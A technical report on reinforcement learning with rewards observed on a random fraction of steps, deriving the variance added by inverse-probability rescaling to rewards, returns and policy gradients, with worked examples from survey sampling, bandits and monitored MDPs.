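# Rewards seen on a random fraction of steps and divided by that fraction: the cost in variance

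## Learning when the reward is not always seen

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The standard theory assumes that the agent receives a reward after every action. Often, though, a human grader is away or a sensor fails, and the agent sees rewards on only a fraction p of its steps. A simple fix is to record each unseen reward as zero and divide each seen reward by p. This keeps the average correct but makes each recorded reward noisier, and the noise carries over into everything the agent computes from its rewards.

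### The basic terms

At each step t, the agent is in a state s_t, which describes its surroundings, and takes an action a_t. The environment then gives a reward r_t, a single number, and moves to a new state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one game, and a trajectory is the record of its states and actions. The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from that step on, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less: G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + … A policy π_θ(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its adjustable parameters θ are typically the weights of a neural network, and training changes θ to increase the expected return J(θ).

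Policy-gradient methods estimate, from sampled episodes, the direction in which to move θ. The plainest of them is REINFORCE. Ma, in *Policy Gradient (REINFORCE)*, a set of lecture notes, derives its gradient for episodes of T steps:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\bigl(G_t - b(s_t)\bigr)\right]$$

The factor ∇log π is the score, the direction in θ that makes the action just taken more likely. The formula weights each score by the return that followed, so actions with good consequences become more probable. Practical code usually drops the γ^t in front. Ma notes that this works well because it gives larger updates. The program needs the reward numbers, but it doesn't need to know the reward function or how the environment moves from state to state.

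The term b(s_t) is the baseline, a prediction of the return from state s_t. Subtracting it does not change the average gradient, because the score averages to zero in any given state, but it can greatly reduce the variance. In Ma's example, the return is 1001 or 998 with equal chance, and the matching scores are z and −z. The two possible estimates are 1001z and −998z without a baseline, and z and 2z with a baseline of 1000. Both pairs average 1.5z, but each estimate differs from that average by 999.5z without the baseline and by only 0.5z with it.

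A critic is a learned network that predicts returns, and it often serves as the baseline. Actor-critic methods train a policy and a critic together. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) describes Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) as one of the most widely used actor-critic methods.

G_t is the sum of all later rewards, so one unseen reward makes the return incomplete for every earlier step of the episode. If an episode has 100 steps and the learner sees each reward independently with probability 0.9, the chance of a complete return from the first step is about 1 in 38,000. Discarding incomplete returns is therefore hardly practical.

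### Why rewards go unseen

Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, note that an agent may not see its reward because people have limited time, hardware fails, or the reward is available only during training. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, imagine a robot that waters house plants. Its owner cannot comment on every watering, and a moisture sensor in every pot may cost too much.

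Rewards can also go unseen because observing them is expensive. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe a medical trial of two treatments that are cheap to give, but having doctors judge the outcome costs £5,000 per patient. After 200 patients the treatments look almost equal, and at some point it is no longer worth paying for another judgment.

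In all these cases the reward exists whether or not anyone records it. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household agent that spills water while its owner is out. If the floor dries before the owner returns, the agent gets no complaint, but the spill was as bad as if the owner had seen it. The goal is to maximize the sum of all rewards, including those the learner never sees.

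Unseen rewards differ from sparse ones. In a sparse-reward task, the agent sees every reward, but nearly all of them are zero, as in a maze where it earns a reward only at the exit. The agent learns from each zero that its last action earned nothing, but when a reward is unseen, it doesn't learn what the action earned.

The two problems can also occur separately. In *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) describe a corridor with a small coin near the start and a large coin at the far end, where the agent sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button that carries a penalty. They then put an informative, visible reward on every empty tile, so rewards are not sparse. An agent that assumes a high value for anything it has not yet measured still walks to the small coin every time, because it sees no reward there and so never corrects its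 guess.

The terminology is not settled. Govindarajan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Exploiting the Computational Demands of Videos Games*, trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. They lowered the probability of receiving each reward to p and multiplied the remaining rewards by 1/p. They call this a manipulation of "sparsity". In this report's terms, it is random masking with rescaling, although the rewards that reach the agent do become sparser.

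### The mask, and what it may depend on

The mask m_t equals 1 if the learner sees the reward r_t at step t and 0 if it does not. The observation rate p is the probability that m_t = 1. The rescaled reward is m_t·r_t/p. With p = 0.25, a reward of 1 becomes 4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so the average is still 1.

Whether a single probability p is enough depends on what determines which rewards are seen. Statisticians distinguish between data missing completely at random, missing at random, and missing not at random. *Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL* (2025) applies this distinction to missing states in reinforcement learning, but it fits missing rewards just as well.

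When the mask is independent of the state, the action and the reward, every reward has the same chance p of being seen, so the seen rewards are a fair sample of all rewards. The mask is independent by construction when the person running the training tosses a coin to decide which steps go to the grader, and p is then known exactly.

**A mask that depends on state and action.** Suppose a robot spends half its time in a kitchen, where the owner sees 80% of its work, and half in a garage, where the owner sees 20%. The overall rate is 0.5. If every job is worth 1, dividing the observed rewards by 0.5 gives an average of 1.6 in the kitchen and 0.4 in the garage, so the robot learns to prefer the kitchen even though the jobs are worth the same. Dividing by each room's rate gives an average of 1 in both.

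That remedy needs a rate above zero everywhere, because division cannot recover a reward that had no chance of being seen. Deliberate selection can violate this condition. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) starts from a log of behaviour without any rewards and a budget for labelling B chosen states. Every logged step in a chosen state gets its reward, and no other step does.

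The chance of seeing a reward can depend on the reward itself. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) gives two examples. Patients whose symptoms worsen are more likely to skip the questionnaire that would have recorded the change. In online advertising, a visit without a purchase always shows up in the data, but expensive purchases often begin on a phone and end on a desktop computer, which breaks the link to the advertisement.

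Dividing by the overall rate gives a biased estimate when the chance of seeing a reward depends on its value. Suppose the reward for one action in one state is 0 or 10 with equal chance, and the learner sees every 0 but only half of the 10s. The true mean is 5, but the mean of the seen rewards is 3.33. The overall rate is 0.75, so the rescaled reward also averages 3.33, and collecting more data does not help. Dividing each seen 10 by its own rate of 0.5 would correct the bias, but the learner seldom knows how the rate varies with the reward, because it cannot see the missing values.

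Wei and colleagues get around this by using the next state for information about the missing reward. For example, a patient who skipped the questionnaire still has later laboratory results on file. They use the steps with a seen reward to fit a function of state, action and next state whose average matches the reward, then use this function to fill in the missing rewards. The next state must carry enough information about the reward, which is a substantial restriction.

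From here on, except where noted, the mask is independent of state, action and reward, and p is known. This is the easiest of the three cases because dividing the observed rewards by p gives the correct average. Any error therefore comes from variance, not bias.

### Two formal settings

Researchers have mostly studied unseen rewards in settings where the agent can influence which rewards it sees. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) introduced a setting of the same name, in which the agent picks an action and also decides whether to look at the reward. Each look subtracts a fixed amount c > 0 from the agent's total. Schulze and Evans write this total as the sum over steps of R(s_t, a_t) − i_t·c, where i_t is 1 if the agent looks and 0 otherwise. The total includes rewards the agent chose not to look at.

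This small change breaks familiar methods. Taking an action and looking at its reward always yields c less than taking the same action without looking, so an agent that learns which choice yields more learns not to look, and then it learns nothing else. In the simplest version, with one state and several actions to compare, Krueger and colleagues show that the best strategy is to look for some number of steps and then never again, because an agent that stops looking learns nothing new and has fewer steps left in which to use any further knowledge.

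A monitored Markov decision process is more general. A Markov decision process is the standard model of states, actions and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Parisi and colleagues add a second process, the monitor, with its own states, actions and rewards. At each step the monitor passes on either a number or the symbol ⊥, for "unobservable". The agent tries to maximise the environment's true rewards plus the monitor's own, which may be negative if monitoring uses up resources. The monitor's state can be anything that affects visibility, such as a sensor's battery level. A monitor is truthful if every number it passes on is the true reward.

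Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which one monitor action, "ask", always works and carries a fixed penalty c. The independent mask is simpler still. It is a truthful monitor that has one state, one action and no reward of its own, and it shows each reward with probability p. Parisi and colleagues require every reward to be visible sooner or later for learning to reach an optimal policy, and the mask meets this condition as long as p is above zero. Kazemipour and colleagues study the harder problem in which some rewards are never visible, and they prove the first bound on how much experience a monitored agent needs.

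### What to do with an unseen reward

The learner has four options when a reward is missing. The last column gives the average over an independent mask, where r̂ is a predicted reward.

| Option | Seen reward r becomes | Unseen reward becomes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call it zero | r | 0 | p·r |
| Call it zero and rescale | r/p | 0 | r |
| Skip the step | r | no update | r, over the updates made |
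| Predict it | r | r̂ | p·r + (1 − p)·r̂ |

Treating an unseen reward as zero is dangerous when the agent controls which rewards it sees. Parisi and colleagues give an example with three places, A, B and C. Moving from B to A gives a reward of −10, and returning gives +2. Moving from B to C gives −1, and returning gives +1. The best policy is to go back and forth between B and C, for a total reward of 0 per round trip. But an agent that sees its reward only on the way back from A records 0 for the trip there, so it appears to gain 2 per round trip when it actually loses 8.

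A coin-toss mask closes that loophole. At p = 0.5, the round through A averages −4 and the round through C averages 0, so their ranking is unchanged. The ranking can still go wrong when the mask covers only part of the reward. For example, a delivery might be worth 1, which a human confirms a quarter of the time, and have a fuel cost of 0.5, which a meter always reports. If missing confirmations count as zero, a delivery appears to be worth 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 on average, so the agent stays at home. Dividing the confirmed rewards by 0.25 restores the true average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

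Skipping and predicting have been compared mainly in monitored settings. Parisi and colleagues tested variants of Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the return for each action in each state, on three small grids. Each grid had a goal worth 1 and deducted 0.2 for each step of monitoring, and two also had penalty cells worth −10. Agents that treated unseen rewards as zero walked over the penalty cells while unmonitored. Where agents could ask for monitoring, those that skipped unmonitored steps ended up asking for it at every step. On the grid where a button switched the monitor on and off, they moved at random whenever it was off. Agents that replaced each unseen reward with the average of the rewards they had already seen for the same state and action found the best policy on all three grids.

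Mohammedalamen and Bowling found much the same with neural networks in the plant-watering task, which has more than 10^18 states. The agent kept asking to be monitored when it treated unseen rewards as zero, and asked only when it watered if it skipped updates on steps with unseen rewards. When it learned to predict the reward instead, it soon stopped asking and performed best of the three.

These failures are weaker evidence about a random mask, because they come from agents that could choose when their rewards were seen. If each reward is seen at random with probability p, Q-learning can skip the steps with unseen rewards. It then makes a fraction 1 − p fewer updates, but they are no less accurate on average. REINFORCE can't skip these steps as cleanly, because an unseen reward still belongs to the returns of all earlier steps, and leaving it out of those sums treats it as zero. An agent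 can instead predict the unseen rewards, but the results depend on how accurate its model is.

Rescaling has far fewer requirements by comparison, but it increases variance. It needs the value of p, the fraction of steps on which the reward is seen, but no second network. The learner also doesn't have to distinguish true zero rewards from unseen rewards recorded as zero, because both are still zero after division by p.

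## The variance added to a reward and to a return

Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, introduced the technique of dividing each observation by its probability of being selected. They developed it for surveys in which some members of a population are more likely to be selected than others. Their estimator has an exact variance formula, which, applied to rewards instead of survey answers, gives the variance added to a rescaled reward and to a return.

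### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

Suppose a statistician wants to know how many people work for the firms in a town, but has time to visit only some of them. Firm k has y_k employees and enters the sample s with probability π_k. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total divides each sampled number by its probability and adds up the results:

$$\hat{Y} = \sum_{k \in s} \frac{y_k}{\pi_k} = \sum_{k} \delta_k\,\frac{y_k}{\pi_k}$$

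The sum on the right runs over all firms in the town, and δ_k is 1 if a firm is in the sample and 0 otherwise. A sampled firm that had a 1-in-20 chance of selection counts 20 times, to make up for similar firms that the statistician did not visit. Zhu (2023) calls this inverse probability weighting in a set of lecture slides.

The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* proves in one line that the estimate is right on average. Since δ_k averages π_k, each term averages y_k, and the sum averages the true total. The proof requires every π_k to be above zero. The chapter also derives the variance:

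$$V(\hat{Y}) = \sum_i \sum_j (\pi_{ij} - \pi_i \pi_j)\,\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}\,\frac{y_j}{\pi_j}$$

Here π_ij is the probability that firms i and j both enter the sample, and π_ii is π_i. In reinforcement learning, the firms become the steps of an episode, the employees become rewards, δ_k becomes the mask m_k and every π_k becomes p. Each term of the estimate is then the rescaled reward m·r/p.

Survey statisticians can reduce the variance by choosing a different selection probability for each unit. Horvitz and Thompson wanted to base these probabilities on a second variable already known for every unit, such as a firm's floor space. If the sample size is fixed and the probabilities π_k are exactly proportional to the values y_k, the variance is zero, because every sampled y_k/π_k is the same number. A random mask can't reduce the variance this way because it gives every reward the same chance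 p of being seen, whether the reward is 0 or 100.

### A single reward

Take a reward r and hold it fixed, so that only the mask is random. The mean and variance of the rescaled reward are

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{m r}{p} \,\Big|\, r\right] = p \cdot \frac{r}{p} = r, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{m r}{p} \,\Big|\, r\right) = p \cdot \frac{r^2}{p^2} - r^2 = \frac{1-p}{p}\, r^2$$

This variance is the mask noise of a single reward. At p = 0.1, a reward of 1 becomes 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of 9. The standard deviation is 3, three times the reward. A reward of 0 has no mask noise.

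The factor (1 − p)/p equals 1/p − 1. It is 0.11 at p = 0.9, 1 at p = 0.5, 9 at p = 0.1 and 99 at p = 0.01. Halving p adds much more variance when p is already small. Going from p = 1 to p = 0.5 raises the factor by 1, while going from 0.1 to 0.05 raises it by 10.

Rewards usually vary as well. The law of total variance splits the variance of the rescaled reward into the variance of its conditional mean, which is Var(r), and the average of its conditional variance:

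$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{m r}{p}\right) = \mathrm{Var}(r) + \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\mathbb{E}[r^2]$$

The last factor is the second moment, the average of the squared reward, which equals Var(r) plus the square of the mean. So the mask can add a lot of variance to a reward that hardly varies, if that reward is far from zero. Suppose a grader gives scores that average 10 with a variance of 1, and the learner sees one score in ten. The second moment is 101, so the mask adds 9 × 101 = 909 to the variance of 1, and 900 of that comes from the mean.

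Subtracting 10 from each score before masking removes that part. The learner records 10 + m·(r − 10)/p, which still averages r, and the mask adds a variance of only 9. The 10 must be added back, at least when episodes differ in length, because subtracting it from every step would penalize long episodes. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) uses an estimator of this form for expensive labels such as radiologists' readings of chest X-rays, with a model's prediction for each case in place of the fixed 10.

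The variance the mask adds also depends on where zero is on the reward scale. Suppose an agent makes one attempt per episode and succeeds 90% of the time. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the second moment of the reward is 0.9, and at p = 0.1 the mask adds 8.1 to the variance. If success earns 0 and failure earns −1, the second moment is 0.1 and the mask adds 0.9, even though both scales rank all policies the same way.

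Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, discusses this choice for EXP3, an algorithm that picks one of several actions in each round and observes only that action's loss. EXP3 divides the loss by the probability of picking that action, which is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator again. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and an action has probability p, the second moment of the divided loss is at most 1/p, far below the 1/p² possible for an arbitrary quantity between 0 and 1/p. When an adversary sets the losses or rewards, Seldin gets tighter results with losses, but mainly because they make the algorithm explore without an extra mechanism and make the proof easier.

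### Why the best policy stays the same

Unbiased rewards lead to unbiased returns, even when the observation rate varies from place to place. Govindarajan and colleagues prove this in an appendix, although their own experiments with video games used a single rate. They let the probability p(s,a) depend on the state and the action, and define the modified reward as

$$\tilde{R}(s,a) = \frac{R(s,a)}{p(s,a)}\,\eta(s,a)$$

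where η(s,a) is 1 with probability p(s,a) and 0 otherwise. Its average is R(s,a), by the same calculation as for a single reward.

The proof next shows that the modified rewards leave the action value Q^π(s,a) unchanged. This value is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards. With modified rewards, it is the expected value of a discounted sum of terms γ^k·R̃(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}). An expected sum is the sum of the expected terms, so each term can be averaged over its own mask first, which turns every R̃ back into R and gives the original Q^π(s,a). Because every policy keeps its action values, the best policy also stays the same.

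The argument uses only the average of each mask, so the masks of different steps need not be independent. One coin toss can decide whether all the rewards in an episode are seen, and the action values will still be correct.

The theorem does not guarantee that the spread of returns stays the same. An agent that maximizes the average return should choose the same policy as before, but one that also penalizes variance may not, because masking adds more variance to the returns of some policies than others.

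### When the rate depends on the action

An observation rate that varies can change which option looks best unless the learner divides each observed reward by that rate, as in the example of the robot in the kitchen and the garage.

The simplest example is a bandit, a problem with one state and several actions, called arms. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 1, which the learner sees 20% of the time, and arm B always gives a reward of 0.5, which the learner sees 80% of the time.

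| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 |
| Observation rate | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average with unseen rewards as zero | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average after dividing by the arm's rate | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mask noise of one rescaled reward (variance) | 4 | 0.0625 |

Without rescaling, the agent settles on B and loses 0.5 per pull, and more data only reinforces that mistake. With rescaling, it finds A, though A's estimate is much noisier than B's. The true gap of 0.5 reaches twice the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages after about 65 pulls of each arm.

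Skipping unseen rewards would be quicker here, because each arm gives a fixed reward and the learner needs to see it only once. *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome* (Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues, 2024) presents the Horvitz–Thompson estimator as an option when the learner knows the observation probabilities in advance or has a good model of them. The paper warns that the estimator's variance can be high when those probabilities are small or the learner estimates them badly.

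Dividing by an estimated rate can work better than dividing by the true rate p. If an agent pulls an arm n times and sees k payments, the observed rate is k/n. Dividing by k/n instead of p makes the rescaled average equal the plain average of the payments seen. Mahrooghi and colleagues find the same equivalence in their bandits, where they estimate all quantities by counting.

For rewards with mean 10 and variance 1, seen at p = 0.1, the average of 1,000 rescaled rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.95 if they are divided by p, and about 0.1 if they are divided by the observed rate. When the learner happens to see 110 rewards instead of 100, dividing by p inflates the estimate by 10%, and dividing by the observed rate corrects this. Using the observed rate works here because all the rewards come from the same arm. It is less useful for a single step of a long episode, where the agent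 may never visit the same state twice.

Skipping also affects which arms an agent tries later. Chen and Lee (2022), in *Some performance considerations when using multi-armed bandit algorithms*, simulated small clinical trials with two treatments and some missing outcomes. Algorithms that favour exploration kept assigning patients to the treatment with more missing outcomes, because fewer of its outcomes had been observed. Algorithms that favour exploitation quickly moved to whichever treatment had the higher average so far, however few outcomes that average was based on.

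The rate can also depend on something other than the action. Suppose half the readers of an article on a recommendation website finish it and would rate it 1, and 80% of them leave a rating. The other half give up and would rate it 0, and 20% of them leave a rating. The seen ratings average 0.8, but the true mean is 0.5. A second article that every reader would rate 0.6 looks worse than the first, although its true mean is higher.

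If the website records who finished the article, it can correct this by dividing each rating by the rate for that group. Mahrooghi and colleagues prove that for any method that ignores such side information, there is some problem in which the total loss, compared with always choosing the best arm, grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Their own algorithms average the seen rewards within each group and then weight the groups by size.

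### Where the rate is zero

The theorem needs p(s,a) to be above zero everywhere, since division cannot recover a reward that the agent never sees. Suppose the agent never sees what arm A pays, but sees that arm B pays 0.5. It will choose B whether A pays 1 or −1. If B instead pays −0.5, the agent will choose A in both cases. No other calculation can help, because the data are the same whether A pays 1 or −1. Mahrooghi and colleagues therefore assume that the observation probability is positive for every arm and every value of the side information.

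In a problem with many steps, an action's estimated value is wrong whenever the agent might later reach a reward that the learner never sees. The size of the error is the missing reward, discounted and multiplied by the chance of reaching it. An action whose own reward is always seen can therefore look too good because it leads to an unseen penalty.

A tiny rate satisfies the theorem but may not help in practice. At p = 0.001, a reward of 1 appears as 1,000 about once in a thousand visits. After 500 visits, there is still a 61% chance that the agent has seen only zeros. Wei and colleagues cite the high variance of inverse weighting as a reason to fill in missing rewards instead.

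### Masking as a one-sided reading error

A masked reward of 1 that enters the record as 0 looks just like a misread sensor. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, study agents whose reward signal contains such errors. In their simplest case, the true reward is either a high value r₊ or a low value r₋. The agent reads a true r₊ as r₋ with probability e₊, and a true r₋ as r₊ with probability e₋. To correct for this, the agent replaces each reading with a surrogate reward:

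$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(1-e_-)\,r_+ - e_+\,r_-}{1-e_+-e_-} & \text{for a reading of } r_+ \\[2ex] \dfrac{(1-e_+)\,r_- - e_-\,r_+}{1-e_+-e_-} & \text{for a reading of } r_- \end{cases}$$

The surrogate equals the true reward on average. For 0-or-1 rewards under a random mask, r₊ = 1 and r₋ = 0. The mask never makes a true 0 read as 1, so e₋ = 0, but it makes a true 1 read as 0 with probability 1 − p, so e₊ = 1 − p. The denominator is then p, and the surrogate is 1/p for a reading of 1 and 0 for a reading of 0, which is the same as the rescaled reward.

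The match extends to any finite set of reward values that includes 0. Wang and colleagues collect the error probabilities in a confusion matrix C, whose entry in row j and column k is the probability of reading value k when the true value is j. They compute the surrogates as C⁻¹R, where R is the vector of possible rewards. A mask keeps each nonzero value with probability p and turns it into 0 with probability 1 − p, so the surrogate for each value R_k is R_k/p.

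Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with surrogate rewards converges to the correct action values with probability 1 in any finite Markov decision process, provided that its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Their result covers random masking with rescaling as a special case, so the extra noise slows Q-learning but does not change the values it converges to.

Their variance bound is far above the actual variance for a mask, however. For two reward values with maximum R_max, the bound is 4R_max²/(1 − e₊ − e₋)², which becomes 4/p² for 0-or-1 rewards. At p = 0.1 the bound is 400, while the actual variance is at most 9.

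The bound has to cover errors in both directions, which add more variance than the mask does. Suppose the agent misreads both 0s and 1s with probability 0.45. The denominator is 0.1, as it is for the mask at p = 0.1, but the surrogates are now 5.5 and −4.5, and their variance is 24.75 whatever the true reward. Under the mask, the variance is 9 for a true 1 and zero for a true 0. Halving the denominator to 0.05 roughly quadruples the variance from two-sided errors, to about 100, but only about doubles the variance from the mask, to 19 for a true 1. The mask adds less variance because every 1 the agent sees is genuine, whereas two-sided errors produce many false 1s, which make a reading of 1 weak evidence.

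### From rewards to returns

The rescaled return replaces each reward in the discounted sum with its rescaled version. Hold the trajectory and its rewards fixed, and number the steps from k = 0. With step-level masking, an independent coin toss decides the visibility of each reward, so the variances of the terms add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\sum_k \gamma^k \frac{m_k r_k}{p} \,\Big|\, \text{trajectory}\right) = \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\sum_k \gamma^{2k} r_k^2$$

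The survey formula gives the same result. For two different steps i and j, the probability π_ij of seeing both rewards is p², so π_ij − π_iπ_j is zero and only the terms with i = j remain.

The formula squares each reward before adding, so the noise depends on how the return is split among the steps. Consider an episode of 100 steps without discounting, in which the learner sees each reward with probability 0.1. If every step pays 1, the return is 100, and the mask noise has a variance of 9 × 100 = 900 and a standard deviation of 30. The estimate is 10 times the number of rewards seen and falls between 70 and 130 in about three quarters of episodes.

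Now suppose the first 99 steps each give a reward of 0 and the last step gives a reward of 100. The true return is still 100, but the mask noise has variance 9 × 100² = 90,000, a standard deviation of 300. The estimate is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1,000 with probability 0.1. The following table shows the standard deviation of the mask noise for different observation rates, with a true return of 100 throughout.

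| Observation rate p | 100 rewards of 1 | 10 rewards of 10 | 1 reward of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 10.5 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 17 | 55 | 173 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 95 | 300 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 315 | 995 |

For n equal rewards, the standard deviation divided by the return is √((1/p − 1)/n). Spreading the same return over 100 times as many rewards makes the noise 10 times smaller. At p = 0.01, a 100-step episode with an equal reward at every step is about as noisy as an episode at p = 0.5 with a single reward at the end.

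The standard deviation is larger relative to the return towards the end of an episode, because fewer rewards are left to average out. In the example with a reward of 1 per step, the return from the first step is 100 with a standard deviation of 30, while the return from step 91 is 10 with a standard deviation of 9.5. The errors in these returns also overlap, because a reward missing from the return of step 91 is also missing from the returns of all earlier steps. This overlap matters when the returns are used in a policy gradient.

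Discounting changes these results only a little. An endless stream of rewards of 1 with γ = 0.99 also has a return of 100. The sum of γ^(2k) is about 50, so at p = 0.1 the mask adds a variance of about 452, which is a standard deviation of about 21. This is less than the 30 for 100 undiscounted rewards because the return now includes more than 100 rewards, most of them with small weights. For a single delayed reward, discounting shrinks the reward and its standard deviation by the same factor, so the standard deviation is still three times the return.

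How much the mask noise matters also depends on how much returns vary anyway. Averaged over trajectories, the total variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{G}) = \mathrm{Var}(G) + \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^{2k} r_k^2\right]$$

where G is the true return and G̃ the rescaled one. Suppose the mask contributes a standard deviation of 30. If true returns have a standard deviation of 100, the total is 104, and the mask hardly makes a difference. If true returns have a standard deviation of 10, the total is about 32, more than three times as large as with full observation.

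### Fixing the number of seen rewards

When every step has a reward of 1, all of the mask noise comes from variation in the number of rewards the learner sees. Over 100 steps at p = 0.1, that number averages 10 with a standard deviation of 3. If a trainer instead picks exactly 10 of the 100 steps at random and shows the learner those rewards, the estimate is always 100, so there is no mask noise.

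*Unequal probability sampling* gives the variance of a total estimated from a simple random sample of fixed size. If the sample contains n of N values, this variance is N²(1 − n/N)S²/n, where S² is the variance of the N values. It doesn't depend on their mean, so rewards near 10 cause no more noise than rewards near 0 with the same spread. With independent tosses, the variance depends on the second moment instead.

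Fixing the number of seen rewards does not reduce the variance when the only reward comes at the end of the episode. In that case S² is 100, and the formula gives a variance of 90,000, the same as before. The method also requires choosing the steps and knowing the length of the episode in advance, so it can't be used when rewards are missing because of a broken sensor. Even where it works, it removes the noise only from the return of the whole episode. Returns from later steps still vary because the number of seen rewards among the remaining steps varies.

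### One toss for a whole episode

Often a grader reviews either a whole conversation or none of it, and an owner who is out misses everything the robot does. Under episode-level masking, one toss with probability p decides whether the learner sees all the rewards of an episode. In the survey formula, the probability of seeing any two rewards together is now p instead of p². The cross terms no longer vanish, and the mask noise becomes

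$$\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\left(\sum_k \gamma^k r_k\right)^2 = \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right) G^2$$

In the 100-step example at p = 0.1, masking whole episodes gives a standard deviation of 300, whether the return of 100 arrives in small steps or all at once. For a reward of 1 per step, this is ten times the standard deviation under step-level masking, even though the learner sees 10% of rewards on average in both cases. If the reward comes only at the end, the two kinds of masking give the same standard deviation.

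In an intermediate case, the owner is in or out for 10 steps at a time. Each block of ten rewards then acts like one reward of 10, and the standard deviation is 95, as in the middle column of the table.

Step-level masking can be noisier than episode-level masking. Suppose an episode contains 50 gains of 1 and 50 losses of 1, so that its return is 0. Independent tosses at each step reveal some gains without the matching losses, and at p = 0.1 the standard deviation is again 30. A single toss for the episode reveals either all the rewards or none, so the estimate is 0 in both cases and the mask adds no noise. More generally, step-level masking is less noisy when the rewards in an episode mostly have the same sign, but it can lose that advantage when gains and losses cancel.

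### Keeping only complete episodes

A learner could also avoid rescaling by keeping only the episodes in which it saw every reward. This is reasonable under episode-level masking, because a fraction p of episodes is complete and each gives an exact return.

Under step-level masking with p = 0.9, the chance of seeing every reward in a 100-step episode is about 1 in 38,000. If the learner treats the whole episode as one unit and divides its return by that probability, the estimate is still unbiased. But for a return of 100, the estimate's standard deviation is about 19,400, compared with 3.3 if the learner rescales each of 100 equal rewards separately.

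If the learner averages only the complete episodes instead, it avoids that noise but gets a skewed sample when episodes differ in length. At p = 0.9, an episode of 10 steps is complete 35% of the time, about 13,000 times as often as an episode of 100 steps. In a game where a good player survives longer, the learner would discard nearly all its good games and keep mostly early defeats.

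## How the noise enters the policy gradient

A policy gradient multiplies the score of each action by the return that followed it. One reward counts towards the returns of many steps, so its mask noise enters the update through the scores of all those steps. A short calculation gives the resulting variance and shows why a baseline, the standard way to reduce noise in policy gradients, usually does not reduce mask noise.

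### Grouping the gradient by reward

Write z_t for the score at step t. Ma's formula for the policy gradient has one term for each action. Grouping the same terms by reward gives

$$g = \sum_t \gamma^t z_t\,\bigl(G_t - b(s_t)\bigr) = \sum_k \gamma^k r_k \Psi_k - \sum_t \gamma^t b(s_t)\, z_t, \qquad \Psi_k = \sum_{t=0}^{k} z_t$$

In a three-step episode, the last reward is part of all three returns, so it multiplies z_0 + z_1 + z_2, while the first reward multiplies only z_0. *PAGE-PG* (2022) also uses this reward-by-reward form, under the name GPOMDP.

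With step-level masking, the rescaled reward m_k·r_k/p replaces r_k in the first sum. The second sum contains no rewards, so the mask does not affect it, provided the learner fixed its baseline before collecting the episode.

### The variance formula

The derivation here is elementary and not taken from a published paper, although a published theorem agrees with it. Let g̃ be the gradient estimate with rescaled rewards, and let the variance of a vector mean the sum of the variances of its components. The law of total variance again splits the variance in two:

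$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{g}) = \mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\tilde{g} \mid \text{trajectory}]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{g} \mid \text{trajectory})\bigr]$$

Here the trajectory includes its true rewards. Averaging over the mask turns every rescaled reward back into r_k, so the first term is the variance of g, the full-observation variance. In the second term only the coin tosses are random. They are independent, so their variances add up:

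$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{g}) = \mathrm{Var}(g) + \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^{2k} r_k^2\, \lVert \Psi_k \rVert^2\right]$$

The second term is the mask noise of the gradient. It has the same form as the mask noise of a return, except that each squared reward is multiplied by the squared length of that reward's sum of scores.

Huang and Jiang (2019), in *From Importance Sampling to Doubly Robust Policy Gradient*, prove a more general result for random rewards. Their estimator uses learned predictions of action values. For each step, its variance includes a term that is the product of γ^(2k), the variance of the reward given the state and action, and the squared sum of scores. Substituting the variance of a rescaled reward into that term gives the mask noise above. The learned predictions reduce other parts of the variance but do not change this term.

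Huang and Jiang also prove a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased gradient estimate, for problems in which only one path leads to each state. The bound includes the reward term, so a better critic can't remove the mask noise if the learner treats rescaled rewards as ordinary noisy rewards. Keeping track of which rewards were missed gives the learner more information, which a reward model can use to remove some of the noise.

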